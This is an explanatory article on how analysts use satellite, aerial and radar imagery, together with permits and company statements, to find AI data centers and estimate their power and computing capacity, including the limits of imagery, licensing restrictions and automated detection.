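# Satellite Imagery and Remote Sensing of AI Data-Center Construction

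## What a large AI data center consists of, and who watches from above

An AI data center is a building or group of buildings full of computers whose chips are specialised for training and running artificial intelligence. Analysts use satellite images, and sometimes photographs from aircraft and drones, to find these sites, follow their construction, and estimate their electricity and computing capacity. The nonprofit research group Epoch AI, which keeps a large public database of such sites, treats buildings as one data center if they are near each other, usually within 10 km, and share an operator or hardware owner.

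The site in Abilene, Texas, where Oracle runs chips for OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, covers 875 acres (3.5 square kilometres). It had around 3,000 construction workers in July 2025 and needs about $32 billion of buildings and equipment, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. The largest AI data center by electrical capacity is Amazon's site for the AI company Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana. Its computers can draw 1,037 megawatts (MW), about as much as a city the size of San Diego needs. The record capacity for a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

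### From the power line to the open air

A site gets its electricity from the grid through a high-voltage line, from a power plant on the premises, or from both. Abilene's developers planned to start with their own gas turbines and expand with grid power later. The grid line ends at a substation, a yard of transformers and metal frames that lowers the voltage before cables carry the power to the halls. Diesel generators stand in rows beside the buildings in case the main supply fails. The plans for one of the sites serving Anthropic include 238 of them.

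Inside the data hall, the power goes to racks, which are cabinets a little over two metres tall that hold the computers. AI developers want their chips close together because chips that work on the same problem must exchange data quickly. A common rack from the chip designer Nvidia holds 72 graphics processing units (GPUs, the chips that do most AI calculation) and takes up about half a square metre of floor. Its processors use more than 100 kilowatts, Epoch AI notes, roughly ten times the figure for a rack in an ordinary data center.

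Practically all of this electricity becomes heat, so a hall drawing 100 MW releases about 100 MW of heat into its surroundings. Current warms the chips' circuits as it flows through them. The chips do no mechanical work and store almost no energy, and the signals that leave the building on optical fibre carry away a negligible amount. Losses in transformers and power supplies also become heat, as does the electricity that drives the pumps and fans.

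Large fans and air conditioners can cool ordinary data centers, but air absorbs too little heat for racks as dense as Nvidia's. In a modern AI data center, a liquid coolant therefore runs through metal plates mounted on the chips and passes its heat to water, which carries it out of the computer rooms. Two types of chiller commonly remove the heat from this water. An air-cooled chiller, which is like a very large refrigerator with fans on top, pulls outside air over its hot refrigerant coils. A water-cooled chiller passes the heat to a second loop of water, which runs to an outdoor cooling tower, where some of the water evaporates and cools the rest.

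Either way, the last stage releases hot air or water vapour, so it has to stand in the open. One chiller can shed only so much heat and one transformer can pass only so much power, so an operator who doubles the number of racks needs roughly twice the cooling and electrical equipment. Analysts can therefore estimate the power load inside a building from a photograph of its exterior, by counting the cooling units and converting their combined capacity into megawatts.

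Epoch AI's *Methodology* singles out as an exception the standard building of Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, which has no obvious fans outside but can house tens of thousands of Amazon's own AI chips. Epoch's researchers expect that design to become less workable as racks grow denser. In China and some other countries, operators often put the substation under a roof, but the cables coming out of it remain visible.

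### Which megawatts

Press reports tend to give a site's capacity in megawatts without specifying whether the figure is for IT power or facility power. IT power is the electrical power that servers, storage and network equipment can draw. Facility power also includes cooling, conversion losses, lighting and everything else on the site. Facility capacity divided by IT capacity is the peak power usage effectiveness (PUE), and PUE is the industry's usual measure of overhead.

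PUE ordinarily compares the average energy that a facility and its computers consume over some period, and Google's data centers had an average PUE of 1.09 in 2025. Peak PUE compares their capacities instead, and it is higher because the cooling plant has to cope with the hottest afternoon of the summer. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the big cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for everyone else unless it has better evidence about the site. The 1.4 is an average of two published industry figures, 1.44 and 1.35, so it is a guess about a typical facility.

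A site's computing capacity is measured in H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same peak performance in 8-bit arithmetic, a low-precision format common in AI training. The H100 is a widely used AI chip introduced in 2022. A chip twice as fast on this measure counts as two H100e.

Epoch AI explains its data fields using an entry for Abilene from when two buildings were operating. Facility power was 288 MW and IT power was 206 MW, so the peak PUE was 288 ÷ 206, or 1.4. The chips could perform a total of 5.04 × 10²⁰ operations per second. Dividing that by the 1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations per second of one H100 gives 254,674 H100e. The six digits come from the division and don't mean the figure is that precise. For most sites, the number of chips used to calculate such a figure is itself an estimate.

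Less than half of the 288 MW would have reached the AI chips. Working from Nvidia's specifications for one generation of its equipment, Epoch AI calculates that a server needs 1.53 times the power of its AI chips, that all the IT equipment needs 1.14 times the power of the servers, and that the facility needs 1.4 times the power of the IT equipment. The facility therefore needs 2.44 times the power of the chips. If the ratios held at Abilene, the chips accounted for about 118 MW, or 41% of the total. The rest went to other server parts (63 MW), to switches and other equipment between the servers (25 MW), and to cooling and losses (82 MW). The outdoor equipment is sized for the larger figures in this chain, although chip power is the figure that matters to people concerned with AI.

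These figures are all capacities. Sites consume less on average, since chips sit idle and machines go down for maintenance. Epoch AI puts average consumption at 60–80% of capacity, which would be about 173–230 MW for a 288 MW site. A row of chillers looks much the same in a daytime photograph whether the hall behind it is full or half empty. Even people who know the difference between capacity and consumption sometimes confuse them. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* says Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio "uses 691 megawatts of power", though the number came from Epoch's estimates of capacity. Epoch's own front page describes New Carlisle as "drawing" its 1,037 MW.

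Capacity also changes quickly during construction. Abilene had reached 824 MW of IT power and just over a million H100e by December 2026, four times the figures in the example. Companies usually announce the finished size and, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), do not always make clear how much capacity will be running when.

### Who looks, and why

That announcement, on 4 November 2025, opened the database to the public with 13 sites, all in the United States, which held about 15% of the AI computing power that chipmakers had delivered worldwide. A little over a year later it covered 96 sites with 15.1 gigawatts (GW) of IT power and 19.6 GW of facility power. On 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the database covered 46% of the world's AI computing, with a 90% confidence interval from 30% to 79%. Nobody outside the industry has a full count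 of the chips, and the wide interval reflects that uncertainty. Epoch's staff buy high-resolution images, use free ones where they can, and combine them with permits and company statements. Their stated motive is public access. Jean-Stanislas Denain, a senior researcher at Epoch, told 404 Media that insiders have a great deal of proprietary data about AI and most other people have none.

Some companies also do this work commercially. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip industry, maintains a data-center model that draws on satellite images, and sells it to companies for forecasting and business intelligence. The public cannot check its estimates. *The Unseen Progress* (2025), by the satellite-analytics company SynMax, describes the company's approach using a Google campus in Council Bluffs, Iowa. SynMax's analysts compared older and newer images and identified buildings, parking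 lots and vehicles.

The fullest public account of how to read the images is *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, published in 2026 by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a policy research organisation that has long used overhead imagery to study nuclear sites. The study's author, a trained imagery analyst, followed a data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, through its construction and found that the developer's announcements were ahead of the actual building work. A second case study identified the equipment around Colossus, the first large site of Elon Musk's company xAI, in Memphis, Tennessee. The author had also helped annotate images for Epoch's database, so agreement between FAS and Epoch is weaker evidence than agreement between independent sources.

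Journalists use the pictures as illustrations and sometimes find sites themselves. The New York Times, for example, first alerted Epoch to a group of Amazon data centers in Mississippi. Local campaigners use the images to hold companies to their permits. In Memphis, an aerial survey in spring 2025 showed 35 gas turbines at Colossus; according to FAS, the permits covered 15. After public complaints, xAI began removing the extra turbines. Aircraft are expensive, so some groups have turned to free satellite images. In February 2026, the Center for Progressive Reform's webinar *Using Satellite Imagery for Data Center and Land Use Tracking* introduced an open-source method for downloading and processing them. Slides from the Center for Progressive Reform (2026) compare an Amazon site in November 2024 with the same site a year later, at a resolution of ten metres per pixel. This is far too coarse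 for counting fans but can show whether someone has cleared a field.

Governments have different reasons to be interested, since they need to plan their grids and want to know what rivals are building in countries that publish little. Epoch's November 2026 study of a Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia is an example of what outsiders can attempt there. It put the site's computing capacity at 7% of that of Colossus 2, xAI's later and much larger site in the Memphis area.

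*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international limits on AI, six of which include satellite surveillance as a way to find computing capacity that a country has not declared. Satellite surveillance doesn't need permission from the country under suspicion, which is why *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) classes it among "national technical means", the arms-control term for a state's own remote monitoring.

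### The dispute over computing power

Analysts disagree about how much pictures of buildings reveal about computing. In late 2024 Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim, who study the role of computing power in AI policy, argued that satellite images are of limited use for tracking the spread of computing power. According to FAS's summary of their argument, it is difficult to tell from an image how many chips a site has, what type they are and how much power they consume.

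Epoch's own figures show why the doubt is reasonable. New Carlisle has about a tenth more IT power than Colossus 2 (1,037 MW against 946 MW) but about a quarter less computing capacity (818,000 H100e against 1,112,000). The difference comes from the chips, which are indoors and can't be seen from above. An analyst who measured both sites' power perfectly but assumed they used the same hardware would wrongly conclude that New Carlisle had more computing capacity.

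FAS concedes that no optical image can show a GPU, but says images let outsiders independently check visible equipment and construction progress and make broad estimates of capacity. In its example, Epoch AI's estimates for Colossus ranged from about 200 to 500 MW, against a published figure of 300 MW. Epoch is more confident, and says that 80% of its estimates of IT power fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. If so, when it estimates 100 MW, the true figure would be between about 71 and 140 MW four times out of five, which is close enough to tell a large site from a medium-sized one. But the 80% comes from Epoch's own analysis, after its researchers had adjusted their cooling model to fit cases where they knew the answer, and a model is usually more accurate on such cases than on new ones.

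The two sides are partly talking about different quantities. Pilz and Heim doubted images as evidence about chips and consumption, whereas FAS and Epoch defend them mainly as evidence about capacity, and both could be right. Their views do conflict over the conversion from megawatts to H100e. Epoch publishes an H100e figure for every site on its list, and where nobody has disclosed the hardware, it infers the type of chip largely from the owner's identity and purchase records.

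Epoch also doesn't often work from images alone. For Abilene, it had six sources on power, some of them direct reports of capacity. They gave between 139 and 190 MW of facility power per building, and Epoch settled on 147 MW. A government watching a rival that publishes no permits or press releases would lack most such sources, and Pilz and Heim's objection is strongest in that case.

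## What commercial satellites can resolve, how often, and what blocks the view

An analyst without permits or press releases depends on what a sensor recorded, when it recorded it, and whether its owner will sell the image. Analysts usually measure detail by ground sample distance (GSD), the width of ground covered by one image pixel. In a 30 cm image, each pixel holds the average brightness of a 30 cm by 30 cm square of ground, so a smaller GSD means finer detail.

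### The diffraction limit

Light spreads slightly when it passes through the opening of a telescope, so a single point on the ground becomes a small blurred disc on the detector. If two points are too close together, their discs merge and look like one. A better detector doesn't help. For a satellite looking straight down, the smallest separation it can make out is roughly

resolution ≈ 1.22 × wavelength × altitude ÷ aperture

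where the aperture is the diameter of the main mirror. Green light has a wavelength of 550 nanometres, or 5.5 × 10⁻⁷ metres. For a satellite at 500 km with a 1.1 m mirror, the formula gives 1.22 × 5.5 × 10⁻⁷ × 500,000 ÷ 1.1, which is about 0.3 m. The sharpest images in wide commercial use have a GSD of about that size.

However, GSD differs from the diffraction limit. It is the spacing of the pixels, and designers often make it slightly finer than the blur. The American satellite WorldView-3 has a 1.1 m mirror and flies at about 617 km, so the formula gives a diffraction limit of 38 cm, but its GSD is 31 cm. Some vendors sell "15 cm" images that software makes from 30 cm originals. The extra pixels are estimates, so if a fan appears only in the processed version, that is poor evidence that it exists.

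To get 10 cm resolution from 500 km, a satellite would need a 3.4 m mirror, wider than the Hubble Space Telescope's 2.4 m mirror. Flying lower is cheaper, and at 250 km a 1.1 m mirror would resolve about 15 cm. The American company Albedo launched its first satellite for very low orbits in March 2025, aiming for 10 cm images. At such altitudes, drag from the thin air means a satellite must keep firing its thrusters to stay up, and each pass covers a narrower strip of ground.

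Aircraft fly low enough to avoid almost all of the blur that diffraction causes in satellite images. From 3 km up, even a lens 10 cm wide has a diffraction limit of about 2 cm, and aerial surveys of cities commonly reach a ground sample distance of 15 cm or finer. Epoch AI counted 24 fans on each chiller at Abilene in an aerial close-up from the company Vexcel. But someone must fly over the site, which is legal in Texas but not an option for a foreign observer in most countries of interest.

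### What appears at each scale

The table gives the width in pixels of two kinds of fan. The 5.5 m fan is the size Epoch measured on cooling towers at a Google site in Omaha, Nebraska. The 1 m fan represents the much smaller fans on an air-cooled chiller.

| GSD | Typical source | What shows at a data center | 5.5 m tower fan | 1 m chiller fan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | Sentinel-2 | Cleared land, large roofs, main roads | 0.6 pixels | 0.1 pixels |
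| 3 m | Planet's daily satellites | Separate buildings, car parks, equipment yards as patches | 1.8 pixels | 0.3 pixels |
| 50 cm | Many commercial satellites | Generators, substations, blocks of cooling equipment | 11 pixels | 2 pixels |
| 30 cm | The best Vantor and Airbus satellites | Tower fans clearly, chiller fans with difficulty | 18 pixels | 3.3 pixels |
| 10 cm | Aircraft | Individual chiller fans, pipes, exhaust stacks | 55 pixels | 10 pixels |

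Local campaigners use free images at ten-metre resolution from Sentinel-2, a European Union mission. At Ajman, a Sentinel-2 image from 14 October 2024 showed the outline of the plot and a dark line across it. A sharper image a month later showed that the line was the beginning of a paved road, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The Sentinel-2 image was enough to confirm the developer's statement that work had started, but not to identify what the workers were building.

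FAS sets 50 cm as the threshold resolution for identifying equipment. A diesel generator in its container is typically a few metres wide and over ten metres long, so it covers well over a hundred pixels at that resolution. Chiller fans are harder to identify because a 1 m fan covers only about three pixels at 50 cm and nine at 30 cm, and a dark circle of nine pixels is easy to confuse with a vent or a shadow. FAS therefore says that chiller fans are generally distinct only in images finer than 30 cm, whereas Epoch treats 30 cm as good enough to help with the count. The two positions are close, and whether the fans are distinct in a given image probably depends on haze, contrast and the angle of view. An analyst who can't separate the fans can still count the chillers and measure their outlines.

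### Angle and shadow

The quoted GSD applies only when the satellite looks straight down. Satellites can tilt to photograph places beside their track, which gives them more chances to see a site but increases their distance from it and stretches each pixel along the ground. At an altitude of 500 km, a 30-degree tilt enlarges a 30 cm pixel to roughly 35 by 42 cm, so a 1 m fan spans fewer than three pixels instead of 3.3.

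A tilted view also hides part of the ground. Behind a building 20 m high, the same 30-degree tilt hides a strip about 13 m wide, enough to conceal a row of generators standing against the wall. An image taken from the opposite side shows the strip. But an oblique image also shows walls and the sides of machines. The aerial photograph that exposed the extra turbines at Colossus was oblique.

Shadows can hide equipment too, particularly in winter, when the sun is low. With the sun 30 degrees above the horizon, a 20 m wall shades about 35 m of ground. But analysts can also use shadows to measure height. If the sun is 40 degrees above the horizon and a stack casts a 12 m shadow on level ground, the stack is 12 × tan 40°, or about 10 m, tall. Thin objects that are barely visible from above, such as exhaust stacks and the steel frames of a substation, are often easier to spot by their shadows on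 pale concrete.

### Revisit, tasking and archives

Revisit time is the interval between consecutive chances for a satellite or constellation to image the same place. Sentinel-2 passes over a given site about every five days. The company Planet Labs has more than 200 satellites and can photograph most of the world's land once a day, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Blind Spots* (2026). Most of that daily coverage has a resolution of about 3 m. The sharpest satellites cover much narrower strips, and their operators point them at places that customers have requested.

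A buyer can order an existing image from an archive or "task" a satellite to take a new one. Epoch does both through the reseller SkyWatch, using images from Vantor (formerly Maxar) and Airbus. Archived images are cheaper and let analysts look back to the start of construction, but archives contain only what someone had a reason to photograph, so a remote building site that nobody had noticed may have no sharp images from its first year. FAS finds old images easier to obtain than new ones, and considers electro-optical imagery, which records reflected sunlight, better suited to following construction than to monitoring a finished site.

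Vendors have begun to sell monitoring of data-center sites. Vantor's *Gain Greater Visibility Into Data Center Development With Spatial Intelligence* (2026) advertises recurring images of chosen sites to investors and builders, along with software that detects new activity and equipment. This marketing piece gives no figures for how often satellites revisit a site or how often the software is wrong.

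### Cloud

A pass produces an electro-optical image of the site only if the sky is clear. Suppose the chance of clear sky is p on each pass and the passes are independent. The chance that all n passes fail is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one usable image is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The Center for Progressive Reform searches for Sentinel-2 images within a 30-day window, which allows about six passes. If the sky is clear 30% of the time, the chance of getting a usable image in that window is 1 − 0.7⁶, or 88%. With daily passes, the chance exceeds 99.99%.

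The simple formula can overestimate the chance of a clear view, because one overcast day makes the next more likely to be overcast and a wet season can last for months. Suppose a site also has clear skies 30% of the time on average, but the chance of a clear view on each pass is 55% in half the months and 5% in the other half. Six passes would give at least one clear view 99% of the time in a dry month but only 26% of the time in a wet one. The average is 63%, compared with the 88% that the simple formula predicts. Daily passes raise the wet-month figure to 79% if the days within the month are independent, which they aren't quite. Several passes on one day add even less, since the same bank of cloud may stay over the site all afternoon.

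A month without a clear image seldom matters when tracking construction that takes two years, but it matters more when dating a single step, such as the arrival of a row of chillers. If one clear image shows bare concrete and the next, ten weeks later, shows the chillers, the analyst knows only that they arrived sometime in between.

### Radar

Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) satellites can image a site at night and through cloud. They send out their own microwave pulses, with wavelengths of a few centimetres that pass through cloud, and record the echoes. To produce a detailed image, the satellite records echoes from the same spot at many points along its orbit, and a computer combines them as if a single antenna several kilometres long had recorded them. Without this step, by the diffraction formula, a 1.1 m antenna using a 3 cm wavelength at 500 km could not distinguish objects less than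 about 17 km apart.

Resolution is no longer the main obstacle. In August 2023 the American company Umbra released a synthetic aperture radar (SAR) image with 16 cm resolution, according to the website Viventine. Free radar images from Sentinel-1 are much coarser but still show large structures.

Smooth concrete reflects a slanting radar pulse away from the satellite and looks dark, while steel beams and the right angles where walls meet the ground send much of the pulse back and look bright. The frame of a data hall going up on a cleared plot should therefore stand out, even at night or under cloud. Radar is also good at detecting change, because the satellite records the phase of the returning wave as well as its strength. If diggers have disturbed the soil by even a few centimetres between two passes, the phases no longer match. During the war between the United States, Israel and Iran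 that began in 2026, the investigative group Bellingcat used a tool based on Sentinel-1 data to map damage across Iran and the Gulf.

Equipment is harder to identify in radar images. Radar views the ground from the side and places objects by their distance from the satellite. The top of a tall building is nearer than its foot, so the building appears to lean toward the satellite, and its image can fall across the yard where the chillers stand. Ground on the far side of the building returns no echo. The whole image also has a grainy pattern called speckle. Chillers, generator containers and transformers are all metal boxes that produce clusters of bright points, and the circular fan openings that distinguish a chiller in an ordinary photograph may not appear as circles.

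FAS lists the usefulness of SAR and thermal sensors for data centers as a question for future research. Thermal sensors record heat and have coarser pixels. For now, analysts can reasonably use radar to detect that something changed during a cloudy period, then wait for an electro-optical image to identify the change.

### Prices

FAS puts prices at roughly $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre, depending on the provider, the resolution and the area. Abilene's 3.5 square kilometres would cost about $50 at the bottom of that range, but vendors set minimum orders, commonly 25 square kilometres for an archive image and more for a new one, which brings the cheapest purchase to about $375. That fits FAS's figure of hundreds to several thousand dollars per image, and the low hundreds that Columbia Journalism Review reports for Airbus.

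A local newspaper could afford to buy images of a single site. Monthly images of all 96 sites in Epoch's database, at $375 each, would cost $432,000 a year, and fresh images at the finest resolution would cost several times more. This partly explains why public trackers check free Sentinel-2 images for signs of progress and buy sharper ones when there is something to count.

### Licences and shutter control

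American companies need a government licence to photograph the Earth from orbit. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) issues it under rules in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Licensing of Private Remote Sensing Space Systems* (2022), which sort satellite systems into three tiers by who else offers substantially the same data. Tier 1 is for systems whose data is already available from foreign sellers, Tier 2 is for those matched only by other American licensees, and Tier 3 is for those with no match. NOAA (2023) counted 74 licences in Tier 1, one in Tier 2 and 22 in Tier 3.

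The government can temporarily restrict what licensees in Tiers 2 and 3 photograph or distribute, on grounds of national security or foreign policy. These orders are formally "limited-operations directives" but are usually called shutter control. Tier 1 licensees are exempt because an order would do little good where foreign companies could supply the same pictures, according to The National Law Review's *National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) Amends Licensing of Private Remote Sensing*.

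Permanent limits on resolution are now rare. One that remains covers Israel. American companies may not distribute images of the country finer than the resolution NOAA recognises as commercially available, which it set at 40 cm in 2020. At that resolution, a chiller fan is two and a half pixels wide. NOAA can also place temporary conditions on Tier 3 systems, normally for up to three years. When the first of these expired in July 2023, NOAA removed 39 of them, including all those then in force on the type of radar Umbra uses, according to the Office of Space Commerce's *NOAA Eliminates Restrictive Operating Conditions From Commercial Remote Sensing Satellite Licenses*. It kept a few at the request of the Secretary of Defense. Umbra published its 16 cm image less than three weeks later.

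Another clause requires American companies to offer images of a country's territory to its government on request, unless the law or the license forbids it. A government could therefore buy images to see what outsiders can see of its country's data centers.

### What happened in 2025 and 2026

Columbia Journalism Review reports that as of May 2026 the U.S. government had never formally used shutter control. It has limited access to commercial images in other ways. In October 2001 the Pentagon bought all the available time over Afghanistan on the only commercial satellite that could photograph the country at high resolution. In 2025 the United States temporarily cut off Ukraine's access to commercial images it had bought.

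The Iran war brought much broader restrictions. On 6 March 2026 Planet began delaying new images of the Gulf states, Iraq and nearby conflict zones by four days, and on 11 March it extended the delay to 14 days and added Iran. Planet said an enemy might use the pictures to target allied forces. A spokesperson said at the time that no government had ordered the delay, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Satellite companies restrict access to Middle East imagery amid Iran war*. On 4 April Planet made the hold indefinite. This time it said it was complying with a US government request to all satellite imagery providers, Shakil (2026) reported for Reuters. Vantor also restricted access but told Columbia Journalism Review that it had received no explicit request.

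The legal exemption for Tier 1 gave customers little protection, because the companies agreed to a request that the government may not have had the power to impose on all of them. The US government is also the companies' biggest customer. Sam Lair, a researcher at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, told Columbia Journalism Review that a two-week delay would have dealt with the targeting problem and that the case for an indefinite hold was weak. The magazine found no evidence that Iran had used any American vendor's images.

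Planet reopened its archive in early July (SatNews, *Breaking Orbital Silence*, 2026), releasing about 250,000 images taken since 9 March (Кенер, *250 000 снимков показывают масштабы разрушений в Иране*, 2026). The satellites had kept taking images throughout, but customers had waited up to four months to see them. FAS says most data centers take 18 to 30 months to build. Four months is a sixth of a two-year project, long enough for a crew to install much of a building's cooling equipment without Planet's customers seeing it.

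AI data centers are being built in the affected region, including at the Ajman site. Vantor's June brochure shows a data center under construction in Abu Dhabi in an image dated 30 January, a month before the war.

Free European images were also restricted, but less severely. On 26 May the United States asked the EU to delay Sentinel-1 and Sentinel-2 data, and Al Arabiya's *EU grants us request to delay satellite images’ release* (2026) reported in July that the EU had agreed to a 24-hour delay. According to the geospatial blog Malagis, the decision applied only to part of the Gulf of Oman. A day's delay over open water doesn't affect anyone watching buildings, but it shows that the United States can get a foreign public programme to restrict its data.

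The restrictions have since loosened and tightened. In October, the reseller Apollo Mapping told customers in *Update On Global Security Zones & Data Delivery Options* that the zones where it could not deliver high-resolution images had shrunk considerably. For the previous six months, those zones had included some places in Europe and North America as well as the Middle East. On 30 November, Euronews' *Washington kérésére műholdképeket tartanak vissza a közel-keleti háborúról* (2026) reported that Planet was limiting images of the Middle East, including Gaza and southern Lebanon, at the US government's request.

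Two days later, NEWSru.co.il's *Коммерческие спутниковые компании ограничивают съемку Ближнего Востока* (2026), citing the New York Times, reported that the House Intelligence Committee had asked the Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence for a plan to regulate the whole industry. Supporters of the plan want tighter control over what companies sell to customers worldwide. Epoch buys imagery from Vantor, so its work could depend on the result.

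Kevin O'Connell, who has headed the Office of Space Commerce, pointed out that China could easily supply its own pictures of the same places. Other countries can also fill part of the gap. For example, *The Gulf states did not buy imagery independence* (Kelevitch, 2026) gives the ground sample distance of Turkey's Göktürk-1 as 70 cm. At that resolution, most generators and cooling blocks would be visible, but a chiller fan would be less than a pixel and a half wide.

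A buyer who turns to such sources can't be sure the pictures are genuine. The Washington Post used 128 images from Iranian state-affiliated media to assess damage at American bases. Its reporters checked 109 of them against Sentinel-2 images, Kelevitch writes, and also compared them with older Planet images. Sentinel-2's free 10 m images can't show which radar dish lost its cover, but they can show whether a building in a sharper picture has really changed. The same check would work for a new data hall, but not for the number of fans beside it. Governments with their own reconnaissance satellites don't need a commercial vendor, but members of the public who want to test those governments' claims usually do.

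## Finding a site and telling it from a warehouse

The highest-resolution satellites photograph the places their customers request, so an analyst needs at least a rough location before buying a useful image. That location usually comes from written sources. Epoch AI finds new sites through company announcements, news reports, social media, other organisations' databases and its own earlier work on GPU clusters. It knew about Abilene from that earlier work, and the data provider Aterio had reported the Goodnight site in Texas.

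Official paperwork can also help locate sites. A US data center normally needs an air-quality permit for its diesel generators, and the application often gives the address, the owner and the number of buildings planned. In 2024 MISO, which runs the grid in much of the central United States, reported large new loads, many of them data centers. There is no downloadable public queue for planned data centers, as there is for planned power plants, but the energy-tracking company Cleanview still found more than 500 in the United States. According to its *How we identified 500+ planned data centers*, developers often operate through obscure holding companies for as long as possible, as Meta did with Wildcat LLC.

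Searching for one site sometimes turns up others. While Epoch's researchers were looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data center in an Ohio business park, they came across an Amazon site and a Microsoft site nearby.

### Madison County, Mississippi

The New York Times' tip about Amazon's data centers in Mississippi led Epoch to Madison County, which covers about 1,900 square kilometres, but didn't include an address. The researchers searched a large part of the county in Google Earth and noticed a wide area of freshly cleared land. Zooming in, they saw buildings that could be data centers. Using a sharp aerial image, they compared these with an Amazon data center they had already identified in Indiana, and the designs matched. A later satellite image, from October 2025, shows rows of backup generators at the Mississippi site, according to FAS.

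The comparison with Indiana mattered because Amazon's standard building has no obvious fans outside, so an analyst looking only for rows of chillers might have missed it. Large cloud companies repeat their designs, so each confirmed site makes the next easier to recognise. Analysts have no earlier example to compare with a developer's first site or a government project built to its own plan.

Free Sentinel-2 images can replace Google Earth in the first step, and they are more recent. If the researchers still can't find the site, they go back to text and use AI tools to search for documents, which often give a more precise address.

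### Searching without a tip

FAS considers satellite images poorly suited to finding data centers from scratch, because the buildings may be too generic to recognise. A small pilot project reached much the same view in May 2025. *Very Early MVPs of AI OSINT*, a working note on the project, describes a test that was deliberately easy because OpenAI's chief executive had released photographs of the Abilene site and named the town. The project bought a satellite image for $200, received it 90 minutes later, and confirmed the location by matching the ground's texture and a cross-shaped feature with videos of the site.

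Finding data centers that nobody had announced was harder. Google Earth's images were at least a year out of date, and many of the relevant sites were newer than that. The commercial vendor charged $8 per square kilometre, with a minimum order of 25 square kilometres. At that price, a sharp picture of all of Madison County would cost about $15,000, and one of the contiguous United States over $60 million. According to the note, images are most useful for confirming clues from elsewhere.

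The academic study *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) also started from a list of addresses, then used aerial and satellite images to check that each point fell on a building that could reasonably be a large data center. This is a much weaker test than identifying a data center from images without an address. It can also fail if the address belongs to another building on the campus or the image is older than the data center.

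A government with its own reconnaissance satellites doesn't pay for images by the square kilometre. It can photograph a whole region repeatedly, but an analyst or software still has to recognise the data center in the pictures.

### Cooling, generators and a substation

From above, a data hall is a large building with a flat, often pale roof, and so is a warehouse. FAS suggests looking at the edges. If the only things around the building are trucks and loading areas, it is probably a warehouse. Epoch relies on three features that together distinguish a modern AI data center from warehouses and factories:

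- **External cooling.** Rectangular units with fans on top stand around the building or on its roof. In some images the fans appear as dark holes.
- **Backup generators.** These are narrow rectangular boxes in evenly spaced rows along the sides of the hall. They have no fans on top, which helps to tell them from chillers, but exhaust stacks may stick up from them.
- **A substation.** In the United States this is usually an open grey slab carrying transformers, thin steel frames and cables.

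Each of these features is common by itself. Hospitals have chillers and emergency generators, and a steel mill has a substation. Few buildings other than data centers have dozens of cooling units and dozens of generators around one windowless hall, with a high-voltage line ending beside it. The features also have to belong to the same site, and FAS warns that a substation next to a data hall may serve someone else. At Colossus, the main building might not have been identifiable as a data center without the equipment around it.

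Substations are usually outdoors in the United States, but in the United Arab Emirates and China they may be indoors. FAS suggests that Emirati operators do this to keep the equipment cool. Some indoor substations use gas-insulated switchgear, which is compact enough to fit in an ordinary-looking hall. Cables can also run underground, leaving no visible link between the substation and the computers. In all countries, water-cooled chillers are generally indoors, while their cooling towers are outdoors.

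Even a perfect match shows only that the building is a data center. An ordinary cloud data center has the same three features, and Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think satellites are unlikely to tell AI sites from others. They also expect some difficulty with other industrial buildings, where cooling may be the best clue. Cryptocurrency mines are an obvious source of confusion because they are also halls full of hot computers. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the US government has identified 137 of these mines, with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW. Rows of generators should be rarer at mines, which can usually tolerate shutting down when the power fails.

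### Automated detection

A program that recognised data centers automatically could do much of the searching. FAS considers this still "primarily conceptual", since it would need a large set of training images and a model that could reliably tell data centers from other industrial sites.

Guthrie, Oughton and colleagues (2026) tested part of the problem in *Infra-Bench CLS*. They collected free Sentinel images of 18,756 places. Each image shows a 600-metre square centred on a known piece of infrastructure, labelled from OpenStreetMap, a volunteer-maintained map. The researchers trained several models to name the type of infrastructure, such as an airport, a solar farm or a data center. They drew the training and test images from separate blocks of land 200 km wide, so that a model couldn't succeed by memorising features of the surrounding area.

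Their main measure, the F1 score, combines two others. Recall is the share of real data centers that the model labels as data centers. Precision is the share of the model's "data center" labels that are correct. The formula is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The best model, trained on 1.7 billion ordinary photographs from the web, scored 77.6% on data centers. That could mean about 78% for both precision and recall, or 68% precision with 90% recall. The model scored higher only on airports and train stations. Three other models scored between 68% and 71% on data centers.

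This is a good result for images only 60 pixels wide, in which a chiller fan is invisible. The models must have relied on coarser features, perhaps the size and brightness of the roofs and the layout of the campus. They did badly on substations, with best scores of 39% for transmission substations and 33% for distribution substations. The two types look nearly identical at this resolution, and the map's labels for them are unreliable. When the team checked part of New England by hand, only 42% of the substations clearly belonged to one type.

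However, every image in the test had infrastructure at its center. The models had to tell a data center from a sewage works or a power plant, but the benchmark had no class for warehouses, supermarkets or empty fields. In a search of a whole country, nearly every image would show places like these.

Because data centers are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can make most alerts wrong. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, estimates from government survey data that about 943,000 US commercial buildings draw more than 25 kilowatts on average. Suppose 500 of them are AI data centers worth finding, and a program detects 95% of those while wrongly flagging 1% of the other buildings. It would find 475 data centers and raise 9,425 false alarms, so fewer than one in twenty alerts would be right. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would leave about 940 false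 alarms, and only about a third of the alerts would be right.

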